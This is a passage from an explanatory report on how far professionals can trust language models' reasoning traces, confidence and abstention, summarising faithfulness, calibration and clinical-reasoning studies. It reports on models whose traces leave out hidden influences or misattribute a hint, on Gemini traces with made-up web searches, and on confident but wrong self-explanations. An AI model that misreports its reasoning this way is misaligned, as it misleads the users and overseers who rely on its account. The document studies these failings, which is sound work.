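*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports results for 16 leading models on two easy tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school-level word problems. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary to the answer. The share was higher for some models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. But leading models can probably label a film review correctly without writing any steps, so most of the steps they do write will be unnecessary.

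A step can also accurately report work the model did even if it had no effect on the answer. An accountant who adds up a column a second time and gets the same total has still done the second sum. If a model gives the same answer after a step is altered, it has not necessarily ignored that step, because it may have detected the wrong number and corrected for it. These experiments measure how much of a trace the model could have done without, not how much of it is false.

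### When a model has to write its reasoning down

The most important reply to the hint experiments is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but asks whether traces contain enough information to show what a model is doing. It treats the trace as a scratchpad. People write down the parts of a calculation they can't do in their heads, and on this view a model needs to write only the parts it can't do in one pass.

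A model can use the usual hints, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", without writing out any reasoning. METR therefore devised 131 hints of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which hints required written reasoning, METR asked the models to decode each one and reply with only a number.

METR also fixed a flaw in earlier versions of the test, which had used multiple-choice questions and counted a switch to the right answer as a sign that the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52 of 198 such questions wrong, but when METR asked those 52 again without a hint, it got 16 right. So some traces may have left out the hint because the model had not used it. METR therefore switched to mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and whose answers were whole numbers too hard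 to guess. *CRoS* (2026), a study of how to train more faithful traces, instead plants wrong answers to open-ended questions that the model had previously answered correctly.

METR then examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have decoded the hint without writing out its reasoning. It found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the decoding nor mentioned the hint. This is strong evidence that when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the written reasoning shows how the model solved it.

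However, METR's result depends on what it counted as showing the work. In one of its illustrations, a hint reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the trace does the arithmetic correctly but attributes the numbers to a dream. This trace meets METR's looser standard because it includes the steps. When METR required the trace to mention the hint, models were not reliably faithful even with hard hints. METR's prompt also pushed the models to use the hints, which may have made them mention the hints more often.

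The looser standard suits METR's purpose, which is to notice when a model is doing something odd, but it suits a lawyer less well. If a damages estimate rests on a figure from the other side's letter, the trace can show all the arithmetic correctly but be wrong about where the figure came from, which is what the lawyer most needs to know. METR also concedes that simple influences may not appear in the trace. Its examples are flattering the user and considering a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, when screening a job application. These are among the influences an employer or a court would most want to detect.

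Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, offer another defence. They argue that leaving something out makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. Of the traces from one small Llama model that failed the hint test and could be examined further, at least half contained a step that affected the answer. This standard is easy to meet, because one such step is enough. A later version of the paper also covers reasoning models and again finds that many traces that fail the hint test pass other tests.

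They also had models produce many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for a Gemma model, but below 50% for two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava see this as a sign that models often leave the hint out for lack of room. But a doctor normally reads one trace, and the 90% figure is compatible with a low chance that any single trace mentions the hint. If that chance were only 13%, 16 independent traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16).

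METR's reassurance applies only to work that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and the newest models can do more without writing. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI said in September 2026 that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any trace "is greatly expanded". Its tests also suggested that Astra's traces were less faithful in some situations than an earlier model's. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its past models, though still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits continue to find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders can't say how often the traces of current models leave out something that mattered. METR's runs involved models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, so its figure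 of three in 21,272 may not hold for Astra.

### Whether backtracking is a good sign

Readers often judge a trace by its manner. One that tries an approach, spots a mistake and goes back looks careful. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether such behaviour goes with right answers. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 models, mostly small ones, on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images. GPT-4o then marked which of nine behaviours each response contained. For each behaviour they calculated its "lift":

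lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Training for reasoning made three of the nine much more common. The lifts below are for the text-only models. The last column comes from a separate test in which one small model, Qwen3-4B with thinking on, answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times.

| Behaviour | Share of responses, reasoning models | Share of responses, standard models | Lift, in points | Lift within the same question, in points |
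|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Voicing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Nyandwi and colleagues emphasise that the behaviours training makes more common are not the ones that best predict success. That is true, but the last column shows that backtracking is a better sign of success than its overall lift suggests. Hard problems lead to both more backtracking and more wrong answers, which lowers the overall lift. On the same problem, traces with a correction were right considerably more often than traces without one. Corrections were especially useful after a mistake. Among responses in which GPT-4o had found at least one error, those that also contained a correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in the right answer.

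The best predictors included using the right facts for the field and expressing confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning. Neither was much more common in reasoning models. The lift for well-matched confidence was almost 80 points, which is suspiciously large. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labelled the responses, so it may have been more likely to label confidence as justified when the model was right.

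All of these figures are correlations. Corrections may make answers right, or they may be more common in attempts that were already going well. The pattern may also weaken as models grow. In a 32-billion-parameter model that handles images, corrections were associated with a gain of only about 6 points, compared with 30 in a 2-billion-parameter version. So a trace that backtracks is somewhat encouraging, particularly if the correction fixes an identifiable mistake, but a trace that only runs through several possibilities is hardly any more likely to reach the right answer.

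### Reading a summary

Professionals using the leading closed models see at most a summary of the reasoning, while these experiments examined full traces. When another model condenses a trace, it can omit the decisive remark from a faithful one or make a muddled one look orderly. Users therefore can't judge how complete a summary is from disclosure rates for open-weight models, where researchers read the whole trace.

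The raw text might not help much either. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published excerpts from an agent's reasoning after a recent incident, it added "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

Showing people a model's reasoning trace or a summary can make them more likely to accept its mistakes. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment by their group in which participants could not check the answers for themselves, much like a client reading legal advice. Those who saw a trace or a summary trusted the model more than those who saw only its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong.

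A user can also ask the model afterwards why it gave its answer. Researchers test such explanations by changing the question a little and having an observer, usually another model, predict the new answer with and without the explanation. If the explanation gives the real reasons, the predictions should be more accurate with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which covered 18 leading models, found that explanations did improve the predictions, but by less as the changes to the question grew.

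*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are closer to the cases where a professional would demand an explanation. In these cases, explanations from Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of the five observers. The stronger observers did worse after the models were trained to explain themselves, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

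### What a lawyer or doctor may infer

A plausible trace is useful as a list of things to check. If it relies on clause 14.2 of a contract or a potassium level from Tuesday, the reader can check it against the contract or the lab report. A wrong date or a misread clause in the trace is a reason to distrust the answer, even though a model sometimes reaches a correct answer through a faulty step.

Readers can learn much less from what a trace leaves out. A trace that never mentions the client's preferred outcome, or a patient's ethnicity, is not evidence that the model disregarded it, because such simple influences are the most likely to go unrecorded. A model's statement in the trace that it has verified a citation is also weaker evidence than a log showing that it opened the cited judgment, because the log records an action outside the model's own text.

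Professionals can also run a version of the hint test themselves. A doctor who suspects that the referral letter's remark about a clot influenced the model's diagnosis can delete the remark and resubmit the file several times, each in a new conversation, because answers vary between runs. If the diagnosis usually changes, the remark mattered, whatever the trace contained. If it doesn't, the doctor has ruled out one influence but still has to decide whether the surgery, the calf and the pulse point to a clot.

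## Whether reasoning models are overconfident

Even if a model's reasoning trace is faithful, a doctor has to decide how far to rely on its diagnosis. If the model gives 90% confidence to a diagnosis of a blood clot, but such diagnoses are right only 70% of the time, the doctor may skip a scan that the patient needs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reasoning models are overconfident, while another found that they express their confidence better than standard models do. "Overconfident" covers several different failings in these studies.

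### Calibration, tone and abstention

Calibration is the match between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model gets about 80% of its answers right when it states 80% confidence, and an overconfident one gets fewer. To measure this, researchers put answers with similar stated confidence into groups and calculate the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|)

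Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, or 70%. It states 60% confidence in the other 50 and gets 32 right, or 64%.

0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.64 − 0.60| = 0.12

A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0. The measure ignores direction, so this model's slight underconfidence in the second group adds to the error, as does its overconfidence in the first. Errors can be much larger in practice. In *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025), two models that checked reports of clinical trials against CONSORT, a list of items such reports should contain, had errors of 0.78 and 0.74. A common rule of thumb in machine learning is that the error should be below 0.15.

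A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't separate its good answers from its bad ones. If it is right 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but a lawyer can't use those scores to decide which of its citations to check first.

Most professionals never ask a model for a numerical confidence estimate and instead judge its confidence from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) sorts wording into hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") and assertive ("definitely"), and counts a plain statement as qualified. Tone was harder to score than correctness. The two raters' initial agreement was 0.50 for tone and 0.85 for correctness on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. They agreed completely on tone after rereading their definitions and scoring it again.

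A model can also abstain, meaning it declines to answer or asks for missing information. A model that would put its chance of being right at 55% if asked may still write "the limitation period is six years" without a hedge. Even if its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, its tone and its failure to abstain can both mislead the client.

### Why training might reward a guess

Reasoning training usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so "I don't know" earns no more than a mistake. Even a model with only a 10% chance of guessing right scores higher on average if it guesses. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports a similar explanation from OpenAI, that models make things up because developers train and test them like exam candidates, who score better by guessing than by leaving an answer blank.

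A penalty for mistakes would change this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points and abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only when

p − k × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

This argument explains why a model might learn not to abstain, but not why its stated confidence should be wrong. It also gives only a weak reason to expect reasoning models to be worse, since standard models face exam-style tests too. Reasoning could even help, because getting different answers from two attempts at a problem is a good reason for lower confidence in both.

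### Changing a diagnosis by the right amount

Medical schools have used script concordance tests for decades to assess how well someone adjusts a judgment when new facts arrive. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build one. Each question describes a case that even experts find uncertain, proposes a diagnosis, and adds a new finding. The test-taker rates the finding's effect on the diagnosis from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely).

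There is no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test first, and their ratings determine the credit:

credit for a rating = number of experts who chose it ÷ number who chose the most popular rating

Suppose a doctor suspects a clot in a patient's lung, then learns that the patient's brother has asthma. Of ten experts asked how this fact changes the likelihood of a clot, six rate it 0, three rate it +1 and one rates it +2. A rating of 0 then earns 6 ÷ 6 = 1, +1 earns 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and +2 earns 1 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.17. The two negative ratings earn nothing. Someone who chooses +2, treating the asthma as strong evidence of a clot, therefore loses most of the credit.

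McCoy and colleagues published a test of ten models in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They used 750 questions from ten datasets and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

| Model | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
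| o3 | Reasoning | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Reasoning | 52.1% |

The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the exams but performed below senior residents and attending physicians. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* places the models at the level of first- or second-year students.

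The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models. GPT-4o came first with 63.6%, while o1-preview scored 58.5%. The researchers found this surprising because o1-preview had done better on other medical tests. The published version added o3, which came first, so the best standard model no longer beats the best reasoning model on this test. But o1-preview still trailed GPT-4o by about the same margin, and two other reasoning models did worse than o1-preview. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored slightly below the 54.4% that the preprint gave for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older standard model. All of these comparisons are between different products.

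The models consistently lost credit by choosing extreme ratings too often, and Pittman quotes the paper's finding that those tuned for reasoning "Underused the 0 response". According to The Gateway, the new fact was irrelevant in 30% of the questions, and the models treated it as significant in about 90% of those, or about 27 of every 100 questions overall. McCoy told the newspaper that the newer and more powerful reasoning models were especially bad at this. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) reports that some changes meant to improve reasoning had made the overconfidence worse.

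An extreme rating is only indirect evidence of overconfidence, however. The scale labels suggested by Fournier and colleagues are ambiguous, since +2 stands for "very likely", which describes how probable the diagnosis is now, not how much the new fact changed it. A model that already assigned a clot a high probability might choose +2 for an irrelevant fact without being overconfident. Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, discusses the possibility that people can raise their scores by choosing options strategically, without better medical knowledge. If they can, a model that habitually uses the ends of the scale could lose points for that habit alone. The score also measures agreement with a panel, and nobody checks the panel's ratings against real patients' outcomes.

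Still, treating nine out of ten irrelevant facts as significant is too large a failing to blame on labels. It matters in a clinic, where most of what a patient mentions has no bearing on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues also found that o1-preview was not clearly better than GPT-4 at estimating the probability of a disease, though their study in *Science* otherwise favoured it.

It is unclear whether current models have the same weakness. McCoy and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford are building a public set of medical tests that will include script concordance. In May 2026, ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* still listed that part as "Coming soon".

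### Narrowing the possibilities too early

Doctors usually begin with a list of diagnoses that could explain the symptoms and shorten it as results arrive. A model that is too sure of itself might settle on one diagnosis at the start. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study in *JAMA Network Open*, gave 21 models 29 published cases and revealed each case in stages. The models did well at naming the final diagnosis but poorly at listing the possible ones, where their failure rates often exceeded 80%. (Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the press release, applies that figure to every model, which is stronger than the wording of the paper.)

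Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers while doctors keep their uncertainty, but the models' failure rate doesn't establish this. A model received full credit only if it named every correct option and no incorrect one, so listing an extra diagnosis counted as a failure, just as missing one did. The researchers also did not ask the models how confident they were.

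Reasoning models did better overall, with an average score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the others. The score is the area of a five-sided chart, with one corner for each kind of question, divided by the area for a perfect result. For a model that is equally accurate on all five kinds, this is the square of its accuracy, so the averages correspond to accuracies of roughly 87% and 82%:

√0.76 ≈ 0.87 and √0.67 ≈ 0.82

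Rao and colleagues also analyzed individual questions and put the advantage at four points. Even this may have little to do with reasoning, because the reasoning models were generally newer and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore counted as reasoning models but apparently answered without reasoning first.

### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

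The medical tests don't settle whether reasoning models are worse than standard ones at ignoring irrelevant information, but a much larger experiment with economics problems provides better evidence. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. He made a second version of each by adding a passage of about 37 words that looked relevant but did not change the solution. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain the answer, for a total of about 45,000 responses.

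The added passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The results by kind of model were:

| Kind of model | Models | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | −11.4 |
| Can reason, but did not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | −12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | −13.9 |

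Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the three groups' losses are too similar to tell apart statistically. That is right if the loss is measured in points. But as a share of the answers each group had been getting right, the loss was about 17% for models that reason by default and about 31% for those with no reasoning mode. We can't tell from either calculation what reasoning contributes, because only five models have no reasoning mode and the groups differ in many other ways. McCoy's remarks might lead one to expect reasoning models to be more easily distracted than standard ones, but there is no sign of that here.

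A reader would have caught few of the wrong answers by checking only whether the reasoning supported them. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 85% of responses with the passage and 86% of those without it.

Repeating the question helped only a little. With the passage present, models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often between attempts, by roughly one extra switch in every 13 sets of five attempts. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer. A professional who asked five times would therefore rarely be warned by a changed answer.

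The "confidence" in the title refers to how easy a model rates a problem, which is a different measure from stated confidence. In a separate conversation, Akimitsu asked each model to rate a problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. On average, the models rated the versions with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier, although they got them wrong more often. The difference in ratings could well be chance (p = 0.07). The passage also reduced accuracy most on problems that a model had rated easy, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those it had rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without the passage, so their accuracy on those could not fall. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model usually failed even without the passage, the link with rated difficulty was about half as strong and no longer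 statistically significant.

A manager can use difficulty ratings to decide which work to check, but these ratings would have been a poor guide. They also don't measure how sure the models were of their answers, and the rating results don't separate reasoning models from standard ones.

### Doubts that do not reach the answer

A trace sometimes contains the very doubt that a reader would want to know about. The model considers two candidates, writes that it can't decide between them, and then presents one as the answer. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, looked for such cases. Its researchers wrote or collected new questions, ran each one four times, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the certainty in the trace matched the certainty in the answer. The share of responses with a mismatch varied enormously:

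| Model | University course questions | Word puzzles | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 34.7% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.5% | 57.9% | 14.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 7.4% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 46.6% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 45.0% | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The word puzzles have the highest rates for most models, but those rates may be the least worrying. A model that tries many candidate words will express a lot of doubt along the way, and finding one that fits all the clues can justify dropping that doubt. The obscure facts, such as how many goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League, offer no similar check, because thinking longer about a half-remembered number doesn't confirm it.

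The results from Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that models voice doubt mostly on hard questions. Readers who see only the answer need to know when a question was hard, and they lose a sign of this when the answer leaves out the doubt.

A close match between the trace and the answer is not necessarily a good sign either. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces and answers rarely mismatched on obscure facts because both usually expressed certainty. About 40% of its traces on these questions included made-up web searches, though the researchers had not given it web access. The researchers could judge only summaries of Gemini's traces.

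This part of the study left out standard models because they produce no trace to compare with their answers. It shows that reasoning models' answers often sound more certain than their traces, but not that they sound more certain than a standard model's answers.

### Knowing when not to answer

The FlagEval researchers did make same-weights comparisons for abstention. They reused the 39 obscure factual questions and counted how often each model was right, was wrong or declined to answer. The last column is the share of attempted answers that were right.

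| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | 71.8% | 20.5% | 7.7% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 68.6% | 16.7% | 14.7% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 58.3% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 63.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal effort | 59.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% | 63% |
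| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 60.3% | 7.1% | 32.7% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 64.1% | 14.7% | 21.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 64.7% | 26.3% | 9.0% | 71% |

With thinking turned on, Claude declined to answer about twice as often, while Gemini stopped declining altogether. On the questions Claude newly declined, its traces usually began with a note that it might need to look something up. Each change involves only about one to three of the 39 questions per run, so this is weak evidence about either model.

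The effects are much larger for GPT-5-mini. A little reasoning cut its wrong answers from 35% to 7%, mainly because the model declined a third of the questions. More reasoning undid most of that improvement. From low to high effort, right answers rose by about 4 percentage points and wrong answers by 19. One explanation is that a model that keeps searching its memory eventually finds an answer that seems plausible enough to give. Low effort was clearly the best setting for anyone who would rather have no answer than a false one, but a test that counted only right answers would have ranked it below high effort.

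By contrast, more reasoning made the larger GPT-5 more accurate but no more likely to decline a question. It answered 24.4% of the questions incorrectly at minimal effort and 14.7% at high effort, and declined 1.3% at both.

These questions all had answers that someone could look up. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder kind of abstention, using 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Additional training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even on the mathematics and science questions that such training targets. This is the most direct evidence against reasoning models on this point, because it compares them with standard counterparts. A carefully written instruction improved abstention but didn't solve the problem.

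A mathematics problem with a missing number shows how this could happen. A model trained only on solvable problems has never been rewarded for saying that a problem can't be solved, so it assumes a value and carries on. Professional files often have missing numbers. An adviser who fills one in without telling the client serves the client worse than one who asks for it, however good the rest of the calculation is.

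### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. It tested six reasoning models and their standard counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

Higher accuracy alone can make a model better calibrated. If a model always states 95% confidence, an increase in its accuracy from 60% to 90% cuts its expected calibration error from 0.35 to 0.05, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues have evidence that accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. Their calibration improved steadily as the trace progressed, which did not happen in the standard models, and it got worse when the researchers removed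 passages in which the model considered alternatives or went back over its work. Standard models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason in this slower way.

These results fit the idea that a model has reason to lower its confidence when a check fails or it finds a second possible answer. They come from 2025 models answering questions with known answers. A lawyer benefits only by asking the model to state its confidence as a number, since its doubt may not show in an ordinary reply.

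Forecasting is a better test of confidence on uncertain matters, because the forecaster has to give a probability and nobody can know the answer in advance. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters under a scoring rule that punishes overconfidence. A logarithmic rule of this general kind gives the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster had assigned to what actually happened. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the average scores for an honest forecast and an overconfident one are:

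forecast of 70%: 0.7 × ln 0.70 + 0.3 × ln 0.30 ≈ −0.61

forecast of 95%: 0.7 × ln 0.95 + 0.3 × ln 0.05 ≈ −0.93

The overconfident forecaster does worse in the long run despite being on the right side most of the time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

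A badly overconfident team of bots could hardly have come so close, so this is strong evidence that AI systems of 2026 can attach sensible probabilities to uncertain events. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the comparison was between bots and people, with no matched group of standard models, and the bots' builders may have corrected for overconfidence themselves. Combining ten forecasts also tends to moderate the extreme ones, so the result may not apply to a doctor, who usually consults one model.

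### Whether the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible because the researchers asked the models to do different things. Suppose a client asks whether it is too late to bring a claim but doesn't say when the contract was signed. A model may assume a recent date, apply the limitation rule correctly and state 90% confidence. If its legal reasoning is right 90% of the time, it would appear well calibrated in a study like Yoon's, where each question contains the information the model needs. AbstentionBench would count the same reply as a failure because the model should have asked for the date. Longer reasoning could easily improve the legal analysis without leading the model to question the date it assumed.

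The script concordance results may have a similar cause. Exam problems seldom include irrelevant facts, so a model trained on them could learn to find a use for everything it is given. But reasoning may not be the cause, since in the economics experiment the models with no reasoning mode lost just as many points to the irrelevant passage. The tendency may come from the way developers train nearly all language models.

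The claim that reasoning makes models overconfident in general is therefore too broad. It has reasonable support for questions that a model should not answer, but the evidence points the other way for stated probabilities on questions that have answers. The medical results on how much weight models give to new facts come from different products, so researchers would have to run the test with reasoning on and off to find out what reasoning contributes.

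A firm can check a model's stated confidence on the firm's own work by asking for a probability with each answer and recording whether the reviewer found the answer right. If the model has stated 90% confidence 100 times and reviewers found only 70 of those answers right, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the firm should treat the model's "90%" as closer to 70% for that kind of task.

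## How the design of a test changes the result

GPT-6 Astra gained 31 points on financial audits, where each audit had to clear a strict pass mark. Gains were much smaller on ProfBench, which gave partial credit for reports.

A strict mark can make a small improvement look large or make it disappear. Suppose a report passes only if it meets all of 15 criteria, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

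| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 15 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05% |
| 65% | 0.16% |
| 90% | 20.6% |
| 95% | 46.3% |

An improvement of five points per criterion does not show up in the weaker model's score but raises the stronger model's score by 26 points. On these assumptions, Astra's rise from 23.6% to 55.0% would mean it went from meeting about 91% of the criteria to about 96%. This is only an illustration, because real criteria are not independent and the audits may have had more or fewer than 15. Still, the two results may conflict much less than they seem to.

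Other choices can also exaggerate or hide what reasoning adds:

| Choice | Can exaggerate the gain | Can hide the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | An old standard model against a new reasoning model | A small reasoning model against a larger standard one |
| "Off" setting | Forcing a bare answer that no client would want | A model that goes on reasoning in its answer |
| Token limit | A budget that no customer would pay for | A cap that cuts off the trace before the answer |
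| Answer length | Credit for extra length, if the reasoning model writes more | The same credit, if the standard model writes more |
| Grader | A preference for the reasoning model's style | Random errors, which shrink every difference |
| Instructions | A self-contained puzzle | Missing facts that no reasoning can supply |
| Difficulty | Tasks picked because the standard model failed them | Tasks that every model passes or every model fails |

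### When "off" is not off

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off requires a setting in which it does not reason. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, asked Qwen3-32B for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. With thinking off, the model still reasoned, but in its answer instead of in the trace. It wrote that w² + (2w)² = 125, so the width is 5 and the area is 50.

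They tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged whether each response contained at least one explicit step of inference, and its judgments matched those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. These are the shares of responses with such a step:

| Type of question | Lowest thinking setting | Same setting, with an instruction to give only the answer |
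|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended answers. One short equation is enough to count as visible reasoning, so this figure doesn't measure how much the model reasoned. Three lines of algebra would count, though they are much shorter than a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens.

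The measured benefit of reasoning depends heavily on how researchers turn it off. On the open-ended questions, telling models to give only the answer lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models that can turn thinking off completely. Lei and colleagues also began the models' responses for them with "The answer is" and counted only the first answer that followed. The average accuracy of four models then fell from 83.8% to 32.8%, though some of those responses were malformed.

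The open-ended questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, not from professional work. The difficulty is probably greater with a client memo, because a good memo argues from the facts through the rule to a conclusion, so a model with thinking off can do much of its reasoning in the memo itself. ProfBench's small gains therefore show what a separate reasoning phase adds to a report that already contains reasoning. Buyers need to know this, but the gains may understate how much professional work depends on reasoning of some kind.

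The small gains in choosing between two legal answers are harder to explain this way. With reasoning turned off, most of the models that Lei and colleagues tested answered yes-or-no questions without explanation at least 80% of the time, so the setting came much closer to actually removing the reasoning.

Some models have no true "off" setting at all. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral dilemmas at their lowest setting and again with light thinking. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest setting, "minimal", still uses a little reasoning, so for this model the test compared a little reasoning with slightly more. The "on" settings differed even more between companies:

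| Model | Average reasoning tokens with thinking on | Dilemmas on which the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% |

Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning are about two sentences, so its stable verdicts are almost no evidence of what longer reasoning would do. A chart ranking the five models by the "effect of thinking" would partly reflect how much each had thought. Chance may also explain some of the changes, since repeated attempts at the same setting produced different verdicts on up to seven of the 100 dilemmas.

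### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A well-known argument in June 2025 centred on token limits and flawed tasks. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A program checked every move.

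Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, V3. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to roughly zero, though the reasoning models could solve somewhat harder puzzles before this happened. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, despite having plenty of tokens left. They took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

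One of their comparisons gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens. A standard model uses fewer tokens per attempt, so it got more attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts include at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). Counting any success is reasonable when a program can pick out the correct attempt, but a client who receives five memos, one of them good, has to work out which one it is. On professional work, a comparison with equal token totals therefore unfairly favors the standard model unless someone can easily find the good draft.

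Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected that the test had measured typing as much as reasoning. Writing out one move takes about 10 tokens, so the full solution needs roughly

tokens = 10 × (2^N − 1)

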